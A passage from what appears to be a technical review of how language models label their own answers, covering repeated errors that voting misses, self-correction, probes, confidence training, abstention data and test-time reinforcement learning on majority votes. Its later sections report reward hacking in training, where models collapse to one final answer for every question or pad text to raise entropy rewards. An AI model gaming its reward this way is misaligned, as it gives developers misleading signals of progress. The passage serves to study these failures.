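where π is the share of errors that are repeated. On TriviaQA, disagreement had almost the same AUROC for repeated errors in LLaDA and Dream, at 0.506 and 0.511. For LLaDA, with π = 0.774, the overall figure is 0.774 · 0.506 + 0.226 · 0.963 = 0.61. For Dream, with π = 0.303, it is 0.77, even though disagreement detected its scattered errors less well. A developer who sees only the overall figures might conclude that the method works better on Dream, when the main difference is that Dream repeats fewer of its errors.

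The percentages depend on what counts as the same answer. Darshan and colleagues first matched answers by the words they shared. When they instead required each answer to entail the other, as semantic entropy does, the share of repeated errors fell in every case, and its range across models and question sets dropped from 16–77% to 7–56%. Three responses are also a small sample, and for LLaDA, classifications based on three responses matched those based on 18 for only about 79% of errors. A repeated error also need not be a false statement. In one of their examples, Llama responded three times that it could not determine the religion of St George's Cathedral.

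One model can repeat the same wrong answer to a question while another gives varied wrong answers. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated an answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. Asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA gave *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Some of this difference may come from how randomly each model samples, which the researchers could not equalise. They also tested whether repeated errors concern more popular subjects and found no evidence that they do.

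### Do verdicts catch what votes miss?

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which gives a cleaner test of the other kinds of self-label. It calls an error self-consistent only if the model's most probable answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning. It compares equal numbers of self-consistent and other errors with the same set of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets, SciQ (school science) and TriviaQA.

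| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The semantic entropy result again follows almost by definition. P(True) doesn't compare rollouts, so its lower scores on self-consistent errors are more informative. The model's verdict can catch some errors that a vote misses, but it is worse at detecting those errors than others. The probes did best, which suggests that the activations contain information about self-consistent errors that the verdict doesn't fully use. Both probes learned from answers marked with ground truth, so their scores indicate what information the model contains, but not what a developer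 could extract without labels.

Tan and colleagues also counted errors in Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Voting therefore missed a larger share of the remaining errors as models grew. One possible reason is that larger models' answers, including the wrong ones, vary less at the same temperature. The researchers suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training could be the cause, but they did not test either explanation.

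Different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, so a second model can help detect such errors.

### Errors in the model's own text

A model may also know enough to correct an error but fail to do so because the error is in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same mistake in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3". In the other, the model's own reply starts with the wrong answer, and the model has to continue it. Because the mistake is identical, a model that corrects it only in the user's message must have known enough to correct it in its own reply.

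The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted an error, and 448 solutions with genuine errors that language models had made. Tsui measured the shortfall

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's text and 28.4% of those in its own, the shortfall is 1 − 0.284/0.8 = 64.5%. That was the average for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had shortfalls of 52.5% and 41.4%.

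Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average shortfall by 89.3%, with no training. Tsui attributes the problem to the examples used to train assistants, which mostly show polished answers. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", compared with medians of 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its shortfall by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were on subjects other than maths, yet the improvement carried over to maths, so the training probably taught the model to recheck its work rather than supplying facts it lacked.

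Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two smaller models that separates their own text from the user's. Moving the activations towards the user's side increased the number of corrections. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to prompt corrections in another way.

Reasoning models mostly don't have this problem. Their shortfall was small and sometimes negative, meaning that they corrected their own text more often than the user's. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, and turning on the reasoning mode raised it to 84.3%. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on reasoning traces, which still had a shortfall of 49% on the trivial questions.

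The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted, such as "1 + 1 is 3". A model that would never have written that presumably knows better, so the figure doesn't estimate how many of their own mistakes models could fix. Tsui therefore also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share, and asking for a verdict may catch more, because a model can reject an answer without finding the right one.

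The results suggest that a model labelling its own answers would catch more errors if the answer were shown in the user's message, or if the model reasoned before giving a verdict. The test does not measure how often either change would lead the model to reject correct answers, because every item contains an error and a model that always doubted the text would lose no points.

### Special access to its own correctness

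A model may be able to predict its own correctness better than another model can. It might, for example, have an internal signal that a memory is weak, which no other model could observe. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which MMLU questions each of them would answer correctly. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the answer. The table gives the AUROC.

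| Predictor | Model being predicted | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, especially when it could see the answers, so the first two rows don't show that Qwen has special access to its own correctness. Xiao and colleagues attribute the result to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the MMLU questions right and Llama got 78.3%. A predictor that can produce the right answer can compare it with the one it is shown.

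All four predictors learned from marked answers, and this training might hide an advantage that a model had beforehand. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared five smaller models without this training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, and it scored lowest on its own answers. Mistral-7B scored only 0.633 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.844 on them. In these tests, general ability mattered more than having written the answer.

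Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide a real advantage because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. When Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will answer correctly, they also predict fairly well that Llama will, without any access to Llama.

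Researchers trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, taken as the models read a question and before they answered. Each probe predicted whether a particular model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another's. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

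On these questions, the probe on the model's own activations had a small advantage for facts. It beat the best alternative by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC in all nine combinations of three models and three factual question sets. The advantage was absent in the models' early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a memory. In maths the probe had no advantage, with differences ranging from −0.060 to 0.012. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, showed the same pattern on two of the three factual sets but had no advantage on the third.

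The two studies are compatible, since the advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found is too small to show up among all questions. The predictors it beat were also very weak. The differences they published imply that even the probes on a model's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.58 on the factual questions where the models disagreed. Selecting those questions may also exaggerate the gap. When exactly one model is right, any sign that the other model will succeed is evidence that the model being predicted will fail, so it pushes a probe trained on all questions toward the wrong prediction.

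For a developer making self-labels, the model's knowledge of the subject therefore probably matters more than any special access, which is a disadvantage when that knowledge is false. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues in which models that retrieved incorrect knowledge had internal states indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. Tan and colleagues trained probes that did distinguish many self-consistent errors from correct answers, so the internal states cannot always be the same, but training those probes required ground truth.

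## Training confidence and abstention on self-made labels

The probes that detected repeated errors best had learned from answers marked with ground truth. A developer without ground truth can instead use self-labels to train a probe, a stated confidence or an "I don't know" reply. The pipeline is much the same in each case:

1. Collect questions, which need no answer key, and have the model answer them.
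2. Label the answers with a vote, a semantic entropy score, the model's verdicts or another internal signal.
3. Train a probe or the model itself to predict the label, or train the model to decline where the label is "incorrect".
4. Use the result on new questions, where one answer is enough.

The last step is the main practical gain, since a vote needs many rollouts for every new question. But the trained system predicts the label rather than whether the answer is actually correct. Let z be 1 for answers labelled "correct" and 0 for the others, and suppose training minimises the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence. Among answers the system cannot tell apart, this average is lowest when c equals the share labelled "correct".

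In the 100-question example, a system that learned the self-labels would state 100% confidence in all 73 answers labeled correct, including 18 repeated errors. If it couldn't tell these errors from the 55 right answers, training on true labels would teach it to state 55/73, or about 75%, for all 73. That would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't identify the errors. Detecting them requires a feature that differs between the errors and the right answers. Training on true labels can use such a feature if one exists, but training on self-labels gives it no weight because all 73 labels are the same.

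A model that learned from these labels when to abstain would decline 27 questions and answer 73. The share of wrong answers would fall from about 38% to 25%, but all the remaining errors would be repeated ones.

### Semantic entropy probes

Computing semantic entropy usually takes about ten extra answers per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict it from a single answer. For each training question, they recorded the model's activations for one high-probability answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the scores into high and low groups at the threshold that made the scores within each group as similar as possible. The probe, a logistic regression, learned to predict the group from the activations.

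The probes did this with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set. They worked almost as well on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In one check, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

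Some of the highest scores probably come from a shortcut. BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, has many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. A probe can predict low entropy for these just by recognising the type of question.

Kossen and colleagues also trained probes on true correctness labels and compared them with the semantic entropy probes at detecting wrong answers. On new questions from the question sets used in training, the two kinds' average AUROCs were within 0.03 of each other for every model. On question sets not used in training, the semantic entropy probes were better for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. They were less accurate than semantic entropy itself, which takes more compute.

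### Why a self-label can transfer better than a true one

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world, so the activations should contain more information about entropy. In line with this, their probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than the other probes predicted correctness. The other explanation is that a probe trained on true labels may learn something specific to its training questions. For example, if a model is good at geography and bad at sport, the probe can predict correctness by recognising the topic, which may not work on another question set.

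Probes trained on true labels transfer unevenly to other datasets. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers in a model's reasoning were correct. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.82 on new GSM8K problems and 0.80 on MATH, a harder set. On logic puzzles it reached only 0.56, compared with 0.67 for a probe trained on such puzzles. On AIME problems, its calibration worsened more than its ranking, with the calibration error (ECE) rising to 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.69.

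Better transfer on average doesn't imply better detection of repeated errors. Repeated errors have a semantic entropy of 0, so the training labels group them with stable right answers. A probe might still give some of them a high score if their activations resemble those behind a guess. The comparison with true labels counted all errors together, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

### Stated confidence in reasoning models

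In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared self-labels and true labels within one training procedure. They had Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B answer TriviaQA questions 20 times each, with reasoning and a stated confidence. They then replaced each stated confidence with a label and fine-tuned the pretrained version of each model on 10,000 of the edited texts. Another model, Gemma, helped filter out texts whose wording no longer fitted the new number.

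In one text, Qwen names York as the first British city to be European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. Relabeling lowered the confidence to 66 and left the wrong answer in the training data.

The table gives average results on three other sets of factual questions. Only the version trained on vote shares uses self-labels. The last two versions use a probe trained on true correctness marks for answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions.

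| Source of the confidence label | Ground truth used? | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Ministral | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | no | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Vote share of the answer (SC-SD) | no | 0.236 | 0.169 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| True accuracy on the question (EA-SD) | yes | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.747 | 0.734 |
| Probe's score for the answer (Probe-SD) | yes | 0.113 | 0.140 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
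| Probe's average score for the question (Probe-SD-Q) | yes | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.785 | 0.789 |

Training on self-labels alone cut calibration error by 56% for Qwen and 73% for Ministral. Compared with training on true accuracy, it did about as well for Qwen and gave better calibration for Ministral. Self-labels fell short of the probe's labels mainly on questions where the two sets of labels disagreed. On 13.4% of questions, the probe's average was far above the vote share, and the vote share underestimated accuracy by 0.38, so training on votes can also make a model underconfident.

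The probe's scores beat true accuracy, which is surprising because true accuracy was the better estimate of how often the model would be right on the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues made two mixed sets of labels for Qwen. Labels that ranked the training texts by true accuracy but took their values from the probe led to an ECE of 0.233 on the other question sets. Labels with the probe's ranking and the true-accuracy values led to 0.145, so the ranking mattered more than the values.

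They suggest that the model can learn a general rule for the probe's ranking because the ranking comes from the model's own activations. True accuracy also varies in ways that the activations do not reflect, and the model can only memorise that part. This resembles the first explanation for semantic entropy probes. It also suggests that such labels miss repeated errors that look like knowledge in the activations.

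A test on MMLU supports this. Xi and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, every source of confidence gave a high average, between 0.65 and 0.89. The probe averaged 0.67, even though it was trained on ground truth. They conclude that neither the probe nor the models trained on its scores detect confident misconceptions.

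### SECL: confidence trained on the model's own verdicts

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, used verdicts instead of votes. Their method, SECL, adjusts a model's stated confidence while the model works through a stream of questions:

1. The model answers and picks a confidence digit from 0 to 9. The method converts the probabilities of the ten digits into an average confidence c.
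2. The original model, without any updates, judges this answer and several alternatives, which gives a P(True) for each.
3. The method computes a target t, which is essentially the answer's share of the total P(True).
4. If c and t are more than one ten-point band apart, the method trains the model to move c a little towards t.

The third step corrects for models' tendency to accept any answer shown to them. If a model gives its own answer 0.9 and each of four alternatives 0.3, the share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 4 · 0.3) = 0.43. (A temperature setting makes the shares more or less extreme.) The fourth step uses the training target

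ĉ = c + 0.5 · clip(t − c, −0.15, 0.15),

where "clip" limits the difference to 0.15 in either direction. With c = 0.90 and t = 0.43, the target is 0.825. Small steps limit the damage from any one bad verdict.

The stream had 2,000 questions from GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC (school science questions). The method trained on bursts of 50 questions only when a change in the model's token entropy suggested a new kind of question, so it used 6% to 26% of the stream. Calibration error fell by 56% to 78%.

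| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

AUROC fell for three of the four models, so their confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. AUROC can fall even when ECE is low, because a low ECE only requires confidence to match accuracy on average within each group of answers. For example, Llama 3.2-3B answered 57.6% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 57.6% confidence every time, its ECE would have been 0 and its AUROC 0.5.

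The difference is clearest on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Training cut Llama 3.2-3B's ECE from 0.372 to 0.068, but raised its AUROC only from 0.301 to 0.454. AUROC fell to 0.343 for Gemma and 0.407 for Phi, so all three models scored worse than guessing. The adjusted verdicts had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82 for the same models, so the labels contained information about the misconceptions that the stated confidence did not reflect.

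The size of the improvement also depends on the set-up. With the four question sets in reverse order, ECE fell by 16% to 60%. For each model, the temperature in the third step was the one that gave the lowest ECE in exploratory runs. Calculating ECE requires knowing the correct answers, so this choice used some ground truth. For Llama 3.2-3B, the ECE of the verdicts ranged from 0.065 to 0.247 across temperatures.

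For another model, Qwen 2.5-3B, the verdicts had an ECE of 0.257 at best, slightly worse than the 0.247 of the model's stated confidence. The verdicts were therefore not useful as calibration targets for this model, and a developer would need ground truth to discover this.

When Hedna and colleagues replaced the verdicts with agreement among ten answers, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432. They attribute this to overconfidence in the agreement scores, but those scores had an ECE of only 0.093 before training. Vote shares also improved calibration in the study of reasoning models, so the failure probably depends on how the vote interacts with this training procedure, not only on the vote itself.

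### Repeated training on the model's own answers

Training a model on all its own answers amounts to labelling every one correct. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, did this for five rounds with Qwen3-1.7B. In each round, they had the model answer the same 3,000 factual questions and then trained it on its answers. They tested it on 600 English multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU.

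Accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, but the model became more confident. The researchers had first corrected its confidence with a temperature fitted on true answers, and after five rounds the corrected confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Among the 120 answers with the highest confidence, a fifth of the total, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Errors in this group rose from 16 to about 24, an increase that the nearly constant AUROC does not reflect.

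This increase in confidence is an example of sharpening, which is training that concentrates probability on answers the model already favours. It is not an unavoidable result of self-training. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, training on y changes the model's weights in the direction ∇ log p(y). Averaged over answers sampled from the model itself, the change is

Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

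because the probabilities always add up to 1. Each answer raises its own probability, and on average these changes cancel out.

Two common choices upset this balance. The training went through each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer. The sampling also drew only from the most likely words, using just enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, so a word with a probability of 96% came up every time. Over four rounds, the average entropy of the model's next-word probabilities on its own answers fell by 60%. With one pass and unrestricted sampling, entropy stayed flat, although the researchers ran that combination only once.

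In a single run, training on the more confident half of the answers left the model overconfident by 4.6 points, whereas training on a random half left it almost unchanged. A developer who uses high confidence as a sign of correctness makes the same kind of selection.

Sumit and colleagues could undo most of the general overconfidence without new labels. After each round, they chose the temperature that returned the model's average uncertainty to its corrected starting level. For all but one version of the training, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature fitted on true answers. However, the starting level came from true answers, and accuracy stayed nearly constant. If accuracy had fallen, restoring the old level of uncertainty would presumably have left the model overconfident. The correction also changes confidence on all answers, so it cannot single out the errors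 among the most confident ones.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes a way to make training data for abstention:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
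5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training response.

Llama 3 performs almost every step, but the correctness marks are not self-labels, because the passage is outside evidence. The model only has to compare each answer with the passage, as if checking it against an answer key. If the model always answers that Masahito Noto plays baseball but the passage lists football, the judge can mark every answer wrong, and the model learns to decline the question. The procedure can therefore catch repeated errors as well as scattered ones.

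Although the passage comes from the model's own training data, the model doesn't have to recall it, because the text is in the prompt. But any mistakes in the passage carry over to the labels, so an article that repeats a myth could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The Llama 3 developers acknowledge that pretraining data can be false or contradictory, and collected a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where this is common.

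Even accurate labels can go out of date during training. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. The labels came from five attempts at each problem, checked against the true answers. After fine-tuning on the labels alone, the models kept on average only 33.7% of their original performance in maths and 19.9% in science. A model might therefore no longer be able to solve a problem labelled "solve".

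Reinforcement learning that rewarded decisions matching the same labels preserved about 100% of performance and usually produced better decisions. Yang and colleagues also tested each trained model's decisions against new attempts by that model. Self-labels can go out of date during training, so a developer should make new ones before using them to judge the trained model.

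## Training on majority answers

The training in the previous section mostly changed how confident a model is in its answers. Developers can also use self-labels to change the answers, by rewarding a model when its answer to a question matches the one it gives most often. The updated model's answers then determine the next labels, so a wrong label can lead to more wrong labels.

### The training loop

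Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL* (2025). "Test-time" means that the model trains on the very questions it has to answer, without an answer key. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the majority label for each question in a batch.
2. Give the rollouts that match it a reward of 1 and the others 0.
3. Update the model so that rollouts with above-average rewards become more likely, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

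The update depends on each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the question. If seven of ten rollouts match the majority label, the average is 0.7. Those seven have an advantage of 0.3 and the other three have −0.7. If all ten agree, every advantage is 0 and the question no longer changes the model, whether or not the answer is right.

The gains can be large. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 3.3% to 36.7%. Wang and colleagues, who separated the two sources of error in a majority label, also ran it on five models and reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its best point. The table gives accuracy before and after training, in percent, and the number of questions in each set.

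| Model | AIME 2025 (30) | AMC (83) | MATH-500 (500) | MMLU-Pro maths (1,351) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8 → collapse | 22.0 → 33.6 | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.4 → 3.3 | 34.3 → 44.8 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 → 17.4 | 43.1 → 52.7 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8.0 → 15.2 | 46.8 → 53.7 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3 → collapse | 18.5 → 29.9 | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.5 → collapse |

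Every model improved by 5 to 17 points on AMC and MATH-500. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, two models improved, two got worse, and the smallest general model collapsed to 10.9%. Most of these questions have ten options, so it would score about the same by choosing the same letter every time.

The 3.3% on AIME 2025 is 1/30. A model gets this score if, in every rollout, it answers the same one of the 30 problems correctly and the other 29 incorrectly. The 2.4% before training more likely came from occasional right answers to several problems.

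### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward on larger training sets and tested the model on other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, or 17,398 competition problems from the DAPO set. At its peak, each version had roughly double the original model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. For training on MATH or the older AIME problems, majority labels worked about as well as true answers.

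With majority answers on DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell steeply, whereas training with true answers kept improving the model. Each update used 16 problems, so the peak came after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, less than one full pass through the set. Training on MATH also collapsed when it ran for more than two passes through the data.

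The reward rose suddenly when accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's output after the collapse and found essentially random words followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This earns the highest possible reward, because if every rollout ends in "1", then "1" is the majority label for every question and every rollout matches it.

In this kind of collapse, the model learns to give one answer that earns the reward on every question, including those where its majority label used to be right. This differs from becoming more certain of a separate wrong answer to each question. When Shafayat and colleagues took the labels from the original model and kept them fixed, training remained stable, presumably because repeating one answer no longer earned a reward on most questions.

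### The sharpening update

He and colleagues analyse what majority rewards do to the answers to a single question. Let π_k be the model after k updates, and let r(y) be 1 if rollout y matches the majority label and 0 otherwise. They consider the model π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_k),

where the expectation is over rollouts from π. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the current model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

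To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_k(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*. The ideal update therefore multiplies the probability of every matching rollout by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities. If the majority answer had a total probability of p, its new probability is

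p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, the update multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β).

Suppose 1/β = 1 and the most common answer, which is wrong, has a probability of 0.40. The right answer has 0.30, and other answers share the remaining 0.30. The first update raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.40 · 2.718 / (0.40 · 2.718 + 0.60) = 0.64 and shrinks the others in proportion.

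| Ideal updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

If the two answers were swapped, the same updates would raise the right answer from 0.40 to 0.93, because the formula does not depend on which answer is true.

A real update moves the model only part of the way to this ideal. Let η be the fraction of the distance that it covers. Once the majority answer has nearly all the probability, each update multiplies the remaining probability by about

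1 − η · (1 − e^(−1/β)).

With 1/β = 1 and η = 0.1, this is 0.94, so about 6% of the remaining probability disappears with each update.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal. The result also depends on penalizing distance from the current model at each update. If the penalty were for distance from the original model, the ideal in the example would stay at 0.64.

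He and colleagues checked the prediction by training on four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per update. The majority answer never changed on any of the problems, and its vote share ended above 98% on all four. On one problem, the share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. Ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts, often eight, so early votes can be less stable than in this test.

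### Why the theorem predicts a rise but not a fall

If the theorem's assumptions hold for every question, the model will end up always right on questions where its first majority label was right and always wrong on the rest, so its average accuracy will equal that of those labels. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B's majority labels are about 18 points more accurate than its single answers, so ideal training could close that gap and let the model give the majority answer in one attempt.

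This explains how training can improve accuracy without giving the model new knowledge, and why accuracy falls on questions whose majority answer is wrong. But it cannot explain an overall collapse, because it assumes that the majority answers stay the same, which means the accuracy of the labels does too. Accuracy can fall to zero on questions whose majority label was right only if the majority answer changes.

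The theorem also treats each question separately. In He and colleagues' standard run on DAPO, the model saw about 17,000 problems once each, in batches of 64. No question received the repeated updates that the theorem describes, so the changes must have carried over from one question to others. Such carryover can help if the model learns to prefer sound reasoning in general, or hurt if it learns a habit such as always giving the same answer.

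Cross-question effects also mean that the first majority labels do not set a strict upper limit on accuracy. Wang and colleagues followed individual problems and found that models came to solve some that their initial vote had got wrong, but stopped solving some that it had got right.

### Five rewards and their failures

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that a model can compute for itself. One was based on majority voting, and the other four scored how confident the model was in the words it wrote. Training with the majority-vote reward at first matched or slightly exceeded training with true answers. Later, that reward kept rising while its accuracy and the model's accuracy on other problems declined.

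| Reward | What earns a high reward | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low uncertainty about each next word | Repetitive padding |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Words with high average log-probability | Repetitive padding |
| Probability | High probability for the whole text | Very short answers |

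The two entropy rewards are averages over the text, so a model can raise them by adding words that are easy to predict. The probability reward favours short answers because every extra word lowers the product of the word probabilities.

They also varied the temperature, the number of rollouts, the number of problems per weight update and the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Using only one problem per weight update made majority training collapse within 20 steps. With that setting, the model changes many times between one set of rollouts and the next, so the later updates use rewards computed from an older version's rollouts. Adding the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Its β was 0.005, so 1/β in the formula above is 200, and a penalty that weak would hardly limit the concentration on one answer.

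Training collapsed sooner with more rollouts. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16. With four or eight, it lasted through the full pass. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, a larger vote reinforces it more reliably.

Even the most stable settings led to collapse after roughly 1,000 steps, and He and colleagues conclude that all such rewards improve the model's performance at first and then reduce it. Their results for self-certainty are less clear, because changing the number of rollouts led to neither collapse nor much improvement within one pass through the data. A reward that hardly changes the model may take longer to damage it. They also found that using the model's own verdicts as the reward on arithmetic puzzles avoided the collapse.

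In another experiment, they trained the model on one batch of 1,024 problems without sampling new rollouts. They updated it 1,024 times using the first set of votes, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. The labels were fixed, so a wrong vote can't have produced more wrong votes. Fixed labels therefore don't guarantee stability, and the stable run by Shafayat and colleagues probably also depended on sampling new rollouts as the model changed.

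### Training on one problem

To see whether training corrects errors or only strengthens existing preferences, He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes each. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, not a majority vote, so the experiment tests sharpening in general.

The model's most probable answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer. On the two problems that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually right even though the most probable answer was initially wrong, so the reward could select a better answer that the model already produced some of the time.

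Training on one problem could also change the answer to another. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. As the model became more confident in wrong answers to these problems, it began to solve two others it had previously got wrong. But those two had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment. Because they were already known to improve under sharpening, they provide little evidence of how often a randomly chosen problem would benefit.

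### How the number of problems matters

The size of the training set had a large effect on stability. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority rewards on 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems from DAPO. Each run had 600 updates with 32 problems per update, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the set of 512, and once or twice in the largest.

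Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. When the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems were repeated with three random seeds, training on 32 never led to collapse and training on 512 always did. Sizes in between were not tested.

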